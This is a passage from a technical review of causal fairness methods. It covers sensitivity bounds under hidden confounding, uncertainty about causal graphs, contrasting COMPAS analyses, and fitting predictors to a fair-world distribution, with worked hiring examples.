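The statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced a widely used limit in 2006. Take people with the same recorded background C. The odds of A = 1 are the probability of A = 1 divided by the probability of A = 0. Tan's model assumes that learning the hidden cause U as well would change these odds by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | C, U) / odds(A = 1 | C) ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, U carries no information about A and there is no hidden confounding. By Bayes' rule, Γ also limits how much the frequency of a hidden trait can differ between similar people with A = 1 and A = 0. If Γ = 1.5, the trait can be at most 1.5 times as common in either group as in the other.

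In the earlier bow example, half the applicants had a clean record (A = 1). Of these, 60% got the job, compared with 40% of those with a conviction. Without confounding, the effect of a clean record is 0.20. With confounding, it is 0.1 + 0.5 × (s − t), where s is the share of people with convictions who would get the job if they had a clean record, and t is the share of people with clean records who would get it if they had a conviction.

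Let Γ = 1.2. Of the people with clean records, 40% fail to get the job. Among people with convictions, the share who would fail even with a clean record is at most 1.2 times as large, or 48%, so s is at least 0.52. By the same reasoning, t is at most 0.48, and the effect is at least 0.12.

| Γ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1.375 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
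| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| No limit | −0.40 | 0.60 |

An auditor who tolerates effects of up to 0.05 can call the firm discriminatory as long as Γ is below 1.375. At Γ = 1.5, the effect could be zero. This could happen if the firm hires every applicant who has a relative in the trade and no one else, and 60% of people with clean records have such a relative, compared with 40% of people with convictions.

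Verdicts of fairness can be easier to overturn. If the firm hired 51% of people with clean records and 49% of the others, the estimated effect would be 0.02, well within the tolerance of 0.05. But the upper bound exceeds that tolerance once Γ is above about 1.07.

Tan's model limits only the link between the hidden cause and A, so in the worst case the hidden cause decides the outcome completely. Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, limits the link between the hidden cause and the outcome. The analyst states the highest and lowest rates of the outcome that any combination of A and the hidden cause could produce. In the hiring example, the highest rate must be at least 0.6 and the lowest at most 0.4, because those are the group averages. Even setting the rates to exactly 0.6 and 0.4 gives an effect between 0 and 0.20. Peña shows that the interval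 always includes zero, because the method doesn't limit how closely the hidden cause is tied to A, so such an analysis can limit the size of an unfair effect but can never establish that there is one.

### Correlated errors in a counterfactually fair predictor

One of Kusner and colleagues' predictors for law students removed the contribution of race and sex from each student's grades and test score, and used only the remainders. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how unfair such a predictor becomes if the remainders share a hidden cause. Their causal graph stays fixed: race affects college grades and test scores, and grades affect test scores. Only the correlation p between the two error terms varies. The procedure has four steps:

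1. Fit the model with p = 0, compute each student's error terms, and train a predictor of first-year law school grades on them.
2. Fit the model again with p fixed at another value, which changes the estimated effects of race and grades.
3. Use this second model to work out the grades and test score that each student would have had with a different race.
4. Run these through the first model and its predictor, and average the squared difference from the students' actual predictions.

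If p really is 0, the two predictions are the same for every student, so their average squared difference measures counterfactual unfairness under the second model.

In a purely linear model, changing p would not change the prediction. Suppose that switching a student's race adds 2 grade points and 5 test points. With p = 0, the analyst might conclude that each grade point adds 2 test points, so 4 of the 5 test points come through grades and 1 comes directly from race. If a hidden cause explains half of the association between grades and test scores, 2 come through grades and 3 directly from race. Either way, the student would have had 2 more grade points and 5 more test points, so the prediction stays the same. Kilbertus and colleagues used polynomials, so the unfairness they measured comes from curves and interactions in the fitted functions, or from side effects of the fitting.

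On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from 0, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. At every p, unfairness was lower than for two ordinary predictors, one that used race as an input and one that did not.

That comparison uses a different measure for the ordinary predictors. It measures how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than how much a student's prediction would change with race. By this standard, a predictor that gave every student the same score would count as unfair, even though race could not affect the score.

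Kilbertus and colleagues' second dataset came from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. They predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the sensitive attribute. Three error terms have three pairwise correlations, and setting all of them to the maximum is not always the worst case or even possible. For example, if two error terms are uncorrelated, the third cannot have a correlation above about 0.71 with both. They therefore searched for the worst combination step by step, which may miss it. The curve had the same shape as before.

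Neither experiment includes a hidden common cause of race and the other variables. Such causes are the main worry in the bow graph, and they would make even the linear predictor unfair.

### Bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow the sensitive attribute A to share hidden causes with the outcome, with the mediators, and with the background variables. They exclude hidden causes shared by a mediator and the outcome, so their method does not cover a relative who helps an applicant with both the certificate and the job.

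Take the direct effect for women (A = 0), which requires the average of Y(1, M(0)) among women. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The average over everyone is a weighted mix of the women's and the men's averages. The women's average is therefore the overall average minus the men's part, divided by the share of women.
2. The overall average is the sum over m and c of P(Y(1, m) = 1 | c) × P(M(0) = m | c) × P(c). Each of the first two factors involves only one value of A, so a sensitivity model can bound each separately. The parameters are Γ_Y for the outcome and Γ_M for the mediator.
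3. To bound a factor, start from the people who actually have the relevant value of A and reweight them. If they make up a share q of those with the same background, each weight must be between q + (1 − q)/Γ and q + (1 − q) × Γ. The extreme bounds put the largest weights at one end of the distribution and the smallest at the other.
4. Estimate the men's part from the data and combine the pieces.

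In the hiring example with Γ = 1.5, the smallest weight is 0.5 + 0.5/1.5 = 0.83. If everyone had a clean record, at least 0.83 × 60% = 50% would get the job, which matches the earlier calculation.

The last step of the published formulas for the direct and indirect effects mistakenly averages the men's part over the background of the whole population instead of the men's own. Suppose a firm hires every older applicant and no younger ones, half of the applicants are women, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women are older. Sex has no direct effect, but with no hidden confounding the direct-effect formula gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The bounds can be trusted only if the two groups have the same distribution of backgrounds.

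Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to minimise prediction error while keeping both bounds on each of the three effects within a limit. The network's prediction is a known function of its inputs, so hidden causes of the outcome no longer matter and only Γ_M remains. They compare this "robust" predictor with a standard one and a "naive" one, which they train to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding.

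Their synthetic datasets have 20,000 records each and a "confounding level" from 1 to 4. In one setting the hidden variable affects A and the outcome, and at level 2 the results were:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Naive | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
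| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Level 2 is the most favourable case for the robust predictor in this setting. At level 3 its AUC fell to 0.52, while each of the other predictors scored 0.80. A predictor that gives everyone nearly the same score meets almost any fairness limit.

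These experiments are also a poor test of robustness to confounding. According to the published equations, the confounding level sets the hidden variable's average but not its standard deviation, which stays at about 0.14. Variation this small can bias a comparison between similar people by less than half a percentage point, so hidden confounding cannot explain most of the gap between the naive and robust predictors.

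Using real data from the US Survey of Prison Inmates, Schröder and colleagues predicted sentences of up to a year for drug offenders. They treated race as the sensitive attribute and criminal history as the mediator, and set Γ = 2. The standard predictor predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust predictor predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the similar predictions do not confirm that the bounds are correct.

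### Treatment among those who need it

In audits of past decisions about who receives help, unmeasured differences in need can conceal discrimination or look like it. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) examined whether patients who would die without Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, received it at the same rate in every racial group. Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died without the drug. But records from before its release show how often similar patients died untreated, and Byun and colleagues assume that this risk did not change.

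Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the 50 did not need the drug, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 needy patients received it, whatever the doctors knew. Such bounds are useless when deaths are rare, as they were here. Byun and colleagues therefore added a parameter γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would die untreated can be at most γ times as likely to get the drug as those who would survive, or the reverse. If a share r of similar patients would die untreated and doctors treat a share v of them all, the treatment rate among the needy is between

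v / (r + γ(1 − r)) and v / (r + (1 − r)/γ)

When deaths are rare, the interval runs from roughly v/γ to γv. Ignoring sampling error, the intervals for two groups do not overlap until γ² reaches the ratio of the higher treatment rate to the lower.

The analysis covered outpatients eligible for the drug, drawn from a US database of 18.4 million patients, 7.1 million of whom had confirmed COVID-19. Needy Black patients were treated at a lower rate than needy White patients for any γ up to 1.11, and at a lower rate than needy Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21.

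To judge these numbers, Byun and colleagues calculated how much diabetes, a recorded risk factor, changed a patient's chance of treatment, and found a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that only a hidden confounder more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities. That holds for a single confounder, but two independent ones, each as strong as diabetes, could in principle reach a combined factor of 1.09 × 1.09, or about 1.19. This would overturn the comparison with White patients but not the one with Asian patients.

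### Errors in the labels and the sample

An auditor might hope to avoid these difficulties by going back to fairness measures that only compare groups. These don't need a causal model of the attribute, but they do need correct data about the right people. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined three ways in which the data can fall short:

- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when a court knows about convictions but not about all crimes.
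- **Selection.** Some people are missing, such as applicants whom a bank turned down and who therefore have no repayment record.
- **Other policies.** The institution influences the outcome itself, for example by charging some borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Of the benchmark datasets reviewed, 69% had the first problem, 85% had the second, and 85% had the third. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

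For each problem they chose a parameter, such as the share of wrong labels, and used the Autobounds program to find the worst value a fairness measure could take. They applied this to three types of classifier on 14 datasets. Demographic parity, which compares only the predictions, was the most robust. Equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in every group, was more fragile. Predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often in every group, was the most fragile. For a predictor that satisfied equalized odds on the Adult census data, having 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing allowed the largest possible violation.

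If 40 of 1,000 people in a dataset are women with high incomes, and 50 of the 1,000 labels may be wrong, the errors could affect all 40. The predictor's true success rate for such women could then be anything from 0 to 100%. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so these errors don't affect it.

A more specific assumption narrows the bounds, but only helps if it is true. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that, among people with the same true reoffending status, recording errors did not depend on other characteristics. This assumption made one error rate fully identified. They warn that such an assumption creates a false sense of security if it is unrealistic, and advise analysts to start with few assumptions.

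### Who chooses the parameter?

The data cannot determine Γ because they are compatible with any value of it. Schröder and colleagues suggest that experts can often say that a hidden confounder is weaker than some recorded variable, or weaker than some multiple of that variable's strength. If experts cannot, the analyst can increase Γ until the interval includes zero and report the Γ at which this happens. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly propose finding the correlation at which unfairness becomes unacceptable and asking experts whether it is plausible.

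A comparison with recorded variables may be badly misleading, because hidden variables need not be weaker. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, 99% of men and 1% of women had a conviction. If nobody recorded sex, Tan's assumption would hold only for Γ of at least 99. If the strongest recorded variable changed the odds of a clean record by a factor of 1.5, and the analyst used that as the limit, the effect of a clean record would appear to be between −0.03 and 0.015. The true effect is 0.09. Researchers who record the variables that are easiest to measure may also leave out important ones, which is some reason to expect hidden variables to be stronger than recorded ones.

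Expert judgement has a similar weakness, since experts can only assess the confounders they think of. Their task is harder because the methods express confounding on different scales. Tan's Γ is a ratio of odds, Byun and colleagues' γ is a ratio of probabilities, and Kilbertus and colleagues use a correlation, so a value that is modest on one scale may be large on another.

The parameter is most useful when it raises a question people can investigate. In the hiring example, the firm could defend itself by naming a trait that decides who gets the job and is 1.5 times as common among people with clean records. If the firm says the trait is having a relative in the trade, an auditor can survey applicants to check. Without a named trait, a value of 1.5 shows how much confounding the verdict can withstand, but not whether that much exists.

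### Faster bounds and an audit rule

Most methods must repeat the calculation for every dataset and every value of the parameter, so analysts often run a sensitivity analysis only as a final check. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, train a neural network on artificial datasets whose bounds they have already computed. Given a new dataset and a value of Γ, the network predicts both bounds in a single pass, orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods.

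The network of Javurek and colleagues predicts the bounds rather than the effect, which avoids the problem with the 95% intervals for COMPAS. However, the predicted bounds are approximate, and they apply to average outcomes under a treatment, not to effects along chosen paths.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose an audit rule. Before using a model, an institution publishes a causal graph marking the acceptable paths. The auditor then estimates the share of people whose decision would change if their sensitive attribute switched along the unacceptable paths only. The auditor adds a simulated hidden confounder and repeats the estimate, with a 95% confidence interval, at strengths from 0 to 1.5. A finding of non-compliance stands if the interval's lower limit is above 0.05 at every strength.

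The confidence limit accounts for sampling error as well as confounding. In the earlier hiring example, the verdict held up to Γ = 1.375 with unlimited data. With 500 applicants in each group, it holds only up to a Γ of about 1.21, where the lower 95% limit falls to 0.05. This rule protects institutions from false accusations, but a finding of compliance requires a matching test in which the upper limit is below 0.05 at every strength of confounding.

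Kareem and Çeliktaş tried the rule on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants, whose characteristics they matched to summaries from the Palestine Monetary Authority, and on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They considered confounding strengths up to 1.5, but neither test justifies that maximum. When they built direct discrimination by sex into the synthetic data, the estimated share was 0.43, and the lower limit was still about 0.21 at the maximum strength. On German Credit, the estimate was 0.204 and the lower limit never fell below 0.172.

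A wrong graph distorted the estimate far more than the simulated confounder did. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left out the arrow from sex to the decision, the estimate for the synthetic applicants fell from 0.43 to 0.012, and the audit missed the discrimination.

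## What can be said when the causal graph is uncertain?

Mistakes like the missing arrow in Kareem and Çeliktaş's audit are hard to avoid, because analysts rarely know every arrow and can't check all the alternatives by hand. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*). Search programs use data to rule out most of them, but usually end with a class of graphs that fit the data equally well.

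### Graphs that fit the same data

Suppose an employer records whether each applicant has a conviction, whether they have a long gap in their employment history, and whether they got the job. 60% of applicants with a conviction have a gap, compared with 20% of other applicants. The employer ignores convictions and hires 20% of applicants with a gap and 70% of those without. As a result, 40% of applicants with a conviction get the job, compared with 60% of other applicants.

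If convictions cause employment gaps, because people lose their jobs when they go to prison, the graph is conviction → gap → job, and a conviction lowers the chance of being hired by 20 percentage points. If long unemployment instead leads some people into crime, the graph is conviction ← gap → job. The gap is then a confounder, and adjusting for it gives an effect of zero. Neither graph has a hidden confounder, so the effect is identified in both, but its value differs between them.

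Search programs cannot distinguish between these graphs because they mostly work by testing which variables are independent. Both graphs imply that convictions and hiring are independent among people with the same gap status, and neither implies any other independence. The graph conviction ← gap ← job implies the same, although the order of events rules it out here. A collision, conviction → gap ← job, can be distinguished from these graphs because it implies that convictions and hiring are independent overall but dependent among people with a gap.

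Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same collisions, where a collision means two unconnected variables with arrows into a third. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this general rule and credits it to Pearl. A partially directed graph represents all the graphs that imply the same independences in one drawing, with an arrow wherever the direction is the same in all of them and a plain line wherever it differs. The example starts as conviction — gap — job. Knowing that hiring comes last turns it into conviction — gap → job, and the effect is −0.20 or 0 depending on the direction of the remaining line.

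Stronger assumptions about the equations can sometimes determine an arrow's direction. Most of the methods below deal with uncertainty about the arrows without such assumptions, but they do assume no hidden confounders and no selection bias. This excludes the main problem of the earlier sections.

### Fairness in several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed making a predictor fair in several competing causal models. They imagine a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race influences whether students need a job, and a job leaves less time to study. Experts might disagree about whether race also affects study in other ways, or whether a job affects graduation apart from its effect on study. Some might also consider hours of study a fair criterion regardless of what influenced them.

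Requiring exact counterfactual fairness in every model leaves little information for prediction. At the start-up, the additive model and the alternative disagree about whether a woman who performs above the women's average would, as a man, have performed above or below the men's average. A predictor that is fair in both models must give the same score to her and both male counterparts, so it cannot tell good male performers from bad ones. Each additional model requires more people to share a score, until in the limit everyone gets the same one.

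Russell and colleagues therefore let a prediction change by up to a small amount ε when the sensitive attribute changes. If a model gives only probabilities for a person's counterfactual features, the change must stay within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the simpler case, where each model gives definite counterfactuals, they train the predictor f to minimise

average prediction error + λ × Σ over models j of the average of max{0, |f(x) − f(xⱼ′)| − ε}

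Here x is a person's actual features and attribute, and xⱼ′ is the values these would take under model j if the attribute were different. The analyst picks the smallest λ that meets the limit.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked where the candidate models would come from. Analysts who don't know the true model rarely have a list of fully specified alternatives. The method also offers no protection if the true model is missing from the list.

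### Sorting the variables

A class of graphs learned from data can replace the handmade list. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses such a class to decide which features a predictor may use. The paper calls a variable a definite descendant of A if A influences it in every graph in the class, a definite non-descendant if A influences it in none, and a possible descendant otherwise. In the example, the employment gap is a possible descendant of the conviction. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is right, because A does not affect any of its inputs.

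If the analyst knows that no other variable in the graph causes A, no variable is left as a merely possible descendant of A, and the partially directed graph works as well as the full one. Every line at A must be an arrow pointing away from it. Suppose one of these arrows leads to B, and a plain line connects B to C, which is not directly connected to A. An arrow from C to B would create a collision at B that would have been detectable in the data, so the arrow must run from B to C. Repeating this argument settles whether A influences each of the other variables.

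The condition is plausible for sex but not for convictions. Zuo and colleagues argue that it should usually hold because, as Kusner and colleagues argued about the mother's race, the causes of a sensitive attribute should also be listed as sensitive.

The tests used linear equations and random graphs with 10 to 40 variables, 100 graphs of each size. In the main experiments, each partially directed graph was derived from the true graph, so the results leave out any errors a search program would make. The table shows the averages for the ten-variable graphs. Unfairness is the average change in a person's prediction when A changes.

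| Features used | Unfairness | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 |
| Definite non-descendants | 0 | 1.137 |

Excluding the true descendants of A from the predictors raises the error by more than 70%. Not knowing which variables they are adds another 7%, or 21% in the graphs with 30 variables. Including possible descendants looks like a good compromise on average, but the unfairness varies widely between graphs, with a standard deviation of 0.123. An analyst with a single dataset can't tell whether a possible descendant is a true one.

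Zuo and colleagues also predicted the mathematics grades of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Assuming that nothing in the data causes sex, they found that sex had four descendants, which were study time, going out, weekday drinking, and weekend drinking. Leaving out sex and these four features raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51 and reduced the measured unfairness from 0.761 to zero. The figure of zero assumes that the learned graph is right and that sex affects none of the remaining features.

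### Limiting the worst case

Instead of discarding descendants, one can use every feature and limit the effect of A on the prediction. The standard here is interventional fairness. If W is a feature that people accept as a fair criterion, such as the construction firm's strength test, it requires that

P(Ŷ(a, w) = y) = P(Ŷ(a′, w) = y)

for all predictions y, test scores w and attribute values a and a′. Each side refers to a single world, so no cross-world assumption is needed. Because it compares whole populations, the standard is also weaker than counterfactual fairness, and a predictor can meet it even under the reversal model, where switching A changes everyone's result.

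In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) add the prediction to the partially directed graph, with an arrow from every feature to it, and prove that the result is still a valid partially directed graph. The effect of A on the prediction can then be identified even when the full graph cannot be. If there is no separate fair criterion W, the effect is identifiable when every line at A has an arrowhead, because the analyst then knows the causes of A and can adjust for them, whatever the directions of the other lines.

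Li and colleagues handle the case where plain lines join A to other variables, each of which could be a cause or an effect of A. Two unconnected causes of A would form a collision, so several of these neighbours can all be causes only if every pair of them is connected. If A has three such neighbours with no connections between them, at most one can be a cause, which leaves four possibilities. For each possible set of causes, the method adjusts for that set and estimates the effect of A on the prediction. It trains the predictor to keep the largest of these estimates small. In the conviction example, it would restrict the use of employment gaps as though convictions caused them.

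Both methods need a correct partially directed graph. With many variables, a search program must run many independence tests, and errors in those tests accumulate. Chikahara (2026) therefore searches for a graph over clusters of variables in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*. For a physically demanding job, one cluster might contain gender and nationality, and three others might contain physical test scores, medical results, and education. An arrow runs from one cluster to another if any variable in the first causes any variable in the second.

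Arrows between clusters carry less information than arrows between variables. Suppose gender affects only an applicant's grip strength, and education affects only their running time. Both arrows then lead into the cluster of physical scores, although no single score is affected by both gender and education. The search method that Chikahara uses marks such cases on the graph. His algorithm then lists sets of clusters to adjust for, at least one of which is valid for the true cluster graph. It calculates the difference between the distributions of predictions using each set, and penalises the largest difference. If the marks leave it unclear whether a set is valid, the algorithm splits some clusters into single variables and searches again.

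The user has to choose clusters that do not cause each other in a circle. A cluster with both a trade certificate and a later promotion would break this rule if the certificate led to experience, which led to the promotion.

In simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters and linear equations, Chikahara's predictor had an average unfairness of 0.020. Zuo and colleagues' 2024 method scored 0.040 with almost the same prediction error, and Li and colleagues' method scored 0.052 with a larger error. With only 15 variables, the cluster method scored 0.060 and the 2024 method 0.069, which is a small difference given how much the results varied between datasets. This fits the argument that clusters help most when there are many variables. Chikahara also used three real datasets, the third of which covers students at the Open University:

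| Dataset | AUC, all features | AUC, cluster method | Unfairness, all features | Unfairness, cluster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| German Credit | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| OULAD | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

Nobody knows the true graphs for these data, so he measured unfairness with graphs from earlier papers. If those graphs are wrong, the last two columns are wrong too.

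### Resampling the search

A search program may also return a different class of graphs if the data change slightly. Kilbertus and colleagues kept the graph fixed and varied the hidden confounding. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden confounding and vary the graph:

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a search program on each. The analyst can impose restrictions, such as a time order.
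2. List all the fully directed graphs in each resulting class.
3. Fit a linear causal model to each graph, and use it to work out what each person's features would have been with a different sensitive attribute.
4. Run the classifier on these features and count how many predictions change. Report the average and the middle 95% of the results across all graphs.

They first tried this on 1,000 artificial records with a sensitive attribute A, set by a coin flip, and two other features. They drew 100 samples. The table shows how many of a logistic regression's negative predictions became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

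| Restriction on the search | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| A comes before both features | 57.9% | 50 to 66.7% |
| No arrow from A to the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

The last two intervals don't overlap, so at least one doesn't contain the true share, even though both come from the same data and classifier. A narrow interval means that the search gave stable results under the restriction, but it isn't evidence that the restriction is true.

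The 95% also depends on how the method counts graphs. Every graph in a class counts once, so a sample that leaves many lines undirected contributes more graphs and has more influence. In the conviction example, the class contains two graphs once hiring comes last, and averaging their effects gives −0.10, which is not the effect in either graph.

Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data, without using race, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They included only African-American and Caucasian defendants, 4,920 for training and 1,230 for testing. With race, age and sex placed before all other variables, the 100 samples produced 352 graphs. The graphs differed in many arrows, but these differences hardly affected the result. Changing race from Caucasian to African-American turned 26.5% of the logistic regression's negative predictions positive,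 with an interval of 24.5% to 29.1%. For another classifier, the figure and both ends of its interval were 28.8%.

On the Adult census data, the method found no clear unfairness without restrictions, but it found clear unfairness against women when sex and the other demographic variables had to come first in the causal order. The published counts for the restricted search cannot be right, because they give 29 different partially directed graphs from 10 samples but only 16 fully directed graphs in total, and each partially directed graph represents a class that must contain at least one fully directed graph. Fawkes and colleagues showed that the way people entered this dataset also violates the assumption of no selection.

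### Two analyses of COMPAS

Two other studies of COMPAS reached very different conclusions about the direct effect of race on the risk score. Nabi and Shpitser assumed a graph in which race affects the score both directly and through prior convictions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho and colleagues, used a partly learned graph in which race has no causal path to the score.

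| | Nabi and Shpitser | Rho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | African-American and Caucasian | African-American and all others |
| Outcome | High score, as predicted by their own model fitted without race | Actual score above 5 |
| Graph | Assumed | Search program plus background knowledge |
| Hidden common causes | None | Allowed |
| Direct effect of race | Odds ratio of 2.1 | Zero by construction |
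| Spurious effect of race | Not estimated | 0.235 to 0.277 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Nabi and Shpitser had to model the score because its formula is secret. The figure of 2.1 is the effect on this modelled score, although they describe it as the change in a defendant's odds of reoffending. They estimated a direct effect of 1.3 on actual reoffending.

The two studies don't disagree much about the data. In Rho and colleagues' coding, about 49% of African-American defendants and 23.5% of the others had high scores, an odds ratio of about 3.1. Nabi and Shpitser found 2.1 after accounting for prior convictions, age and gender, in a somewhat different group and with a different outcome.

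The disagreement is mainly about how to explain the association between race and the score that remains among otherwise similar defendants. Nabi and Shpitser's graph has no hidden common causes, so the whole association counts as a direct effect. This includes any part that comes from family history or social status, which COMPAS uses but the dataset lacks. Rho and colleagues used FCI, a search program that allows for hidden common causes, so they could attribute the association to one. They permitted hidden common causes wherever the search did not rule them out. Their sampler can combine results from several graphs, but they used only one graph for each attribute.

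Rho and colleagues suggest the zip code where a defendant lives as an example of the hidden cause. But an adult's address cannot cause their race. If race influences where people live, and the address influences the score, then the path from race to the score through the address is causal rather than spurious. Birthplace or the parents' circumstances would be better candidates for a common cause.

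The contrast is not evidence that the direct effect is zero, or that it is as large as 2.1, because a direct arrow and a hidden common cause can produce the same records, as in the bow graph. But the choice between them can change whether a score is judged fair. Nabi and Shpitser's best guess is that the score is "severely discriminatory", while under Rho and colleagues' graph it is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Rho and colleagues do not conclude that COMPAS is fair. They argue that a spurious effect should count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output, because the algorithm may be using information that stands in for race. They also warn that another search program could produce a different graph, and that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results.

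Valério and colleagues' figures for COMPAS depend on the same choice. Their classifiers do not use race, so changing a person's race can change a prediction only if race influences other features, such as the number of prior convictions. In Rho and colleagues' graph, race does not influence prior convictions. Without that influence, many of the predictions that changed would probably stay the same.

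### Limiting the authority of a claim

A conclusion such as "race has no direct effect on the score" can easily reach a court or regulator without the conditions the analyst attached to it. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions give a fairness claim only as much authority as its causal support justifies. Analysts would disclose the assumptions and omissions that matter, and others could challenge the claim with plausible alternative graphs. "Unresolved" would be an acceptable finding. For each claim, a "Causal Card" would record the graphs considered, whether the claim holds in all of them, and what the institution decided to do.

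They illustrate this with the Adult data, using three search programs to look for causal paths to income:

| Search program | Paths to income |
|---|---|
| PC | From sex, both directly and through marital status, working hours and other variables |
| GES | From sex directly, but none from race |
| FCI | From marital status only; most other relationships unresolved |

According to Zanna and colleagues, an analyst who used only GES could report that the search found no causal path from race to income, but could not claim that race has no influence on income. The dataset does not record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education. The three results also conflict less than they seem to. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it may leave a relationship unresolved where the other two algorithms, which do not allow for them, draw an arrow.

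Zanna and colleagues have not tested the cards with auditors or institutions, and they give no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible. Without such a rule, a company under investigation could make almost any finding look unresolved by proposing enough graphs. Zanna and colleagues recognise that institutions may emphasise uncertainty when it gives them a reason to delay a remedy, and argue that uncertainty about serious discriminatory harm can justify extra precautions.

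## How is a predictor made fair when the unfair effect is identified?

If the unfair effect can be identified from the data, Nabi and Shpitser remove it by fitting the predictor to the fair-world distribution instead of the observed one.

### The fair-world distribution

Let p be the distribution that generated the records. The analyst chooses lower and upper limits for the unfair effect. The fair-world distribution p* is the closest to p of all distributions whose unfair effect lies within these limits. Setting both limits to zero removes the effect. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that the same method could be used for affirmative action, with a lower limit above zero so that a chosen path favours a disadvantaged group.

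*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extends the definition to several effects at once, each with its own limits. Its example is a child-abuse hotline, where race might unfairly influence both the decision to send a caseworker and the later decision to take a child from its family.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q over complete records z, it is

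D(p‖q) = Σ over z of p(z) × log( p(z) / q(z) )

The divergence is zero if p and q are the same, and large if q makes records rare that are common under p.

In the earlier hiring example, 40% of women and 60% of men held a trade certificate, and the direct effect of being a man was 0.10. Suppose half the applicants are women, and only the offer rates may change. The table shows the closest distribution with no direct effect, along with the offer rates that result from ignoring sex.

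| Offer rate | Observed | Closest fair distribution | Sex ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a certificate | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.240 |
| Women with a certificate | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| Men without a certificate | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Men with a certificate | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.560 |

The closest fair distribution still depends on sex. It slightly favours women among applicants without a certificate and men among those with one, but these differences cancel out when averaged using the proportions of women without and with a certificate. The constraint allows this because it applies only to the average.

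In practice nobody knows p, so Nabi and Shpitser use maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the actual records, and in large samples the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence from p. The problem becomes

maximise L(data; α) over α, subject to ε₁ ≤ g(data; α) ≤ ε₂

where α stands for the model's parameters, g is an estimate of the unfair effect, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits. This is often hard to solve. The constraint can be a complicated function of many parameters, and optimisation software may stop at a poor solution.

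The analyst also decides which parts of the model may change. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* proves that allowing more parts to change never moves p* further from p, because every distribution available before is still available. But if the distribution of features changes, the model no longer describes the people who apply.

### When it is enough to drop the sensitive attribute

The constraint is simple if the outcome follows a linear regression without interactions:

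E[Y | A, M, C] = w₀ + w₁A + w₂M + w₃C

The natural direct effect compares A = 1 with A = 0 at the same M and C, so it equals w₁. The analyst only has to keep w₁ between the two limits, which standard software can do. Nabi and Shpitser point out that setting both limits to zero is the same as leaving A out of the regression.

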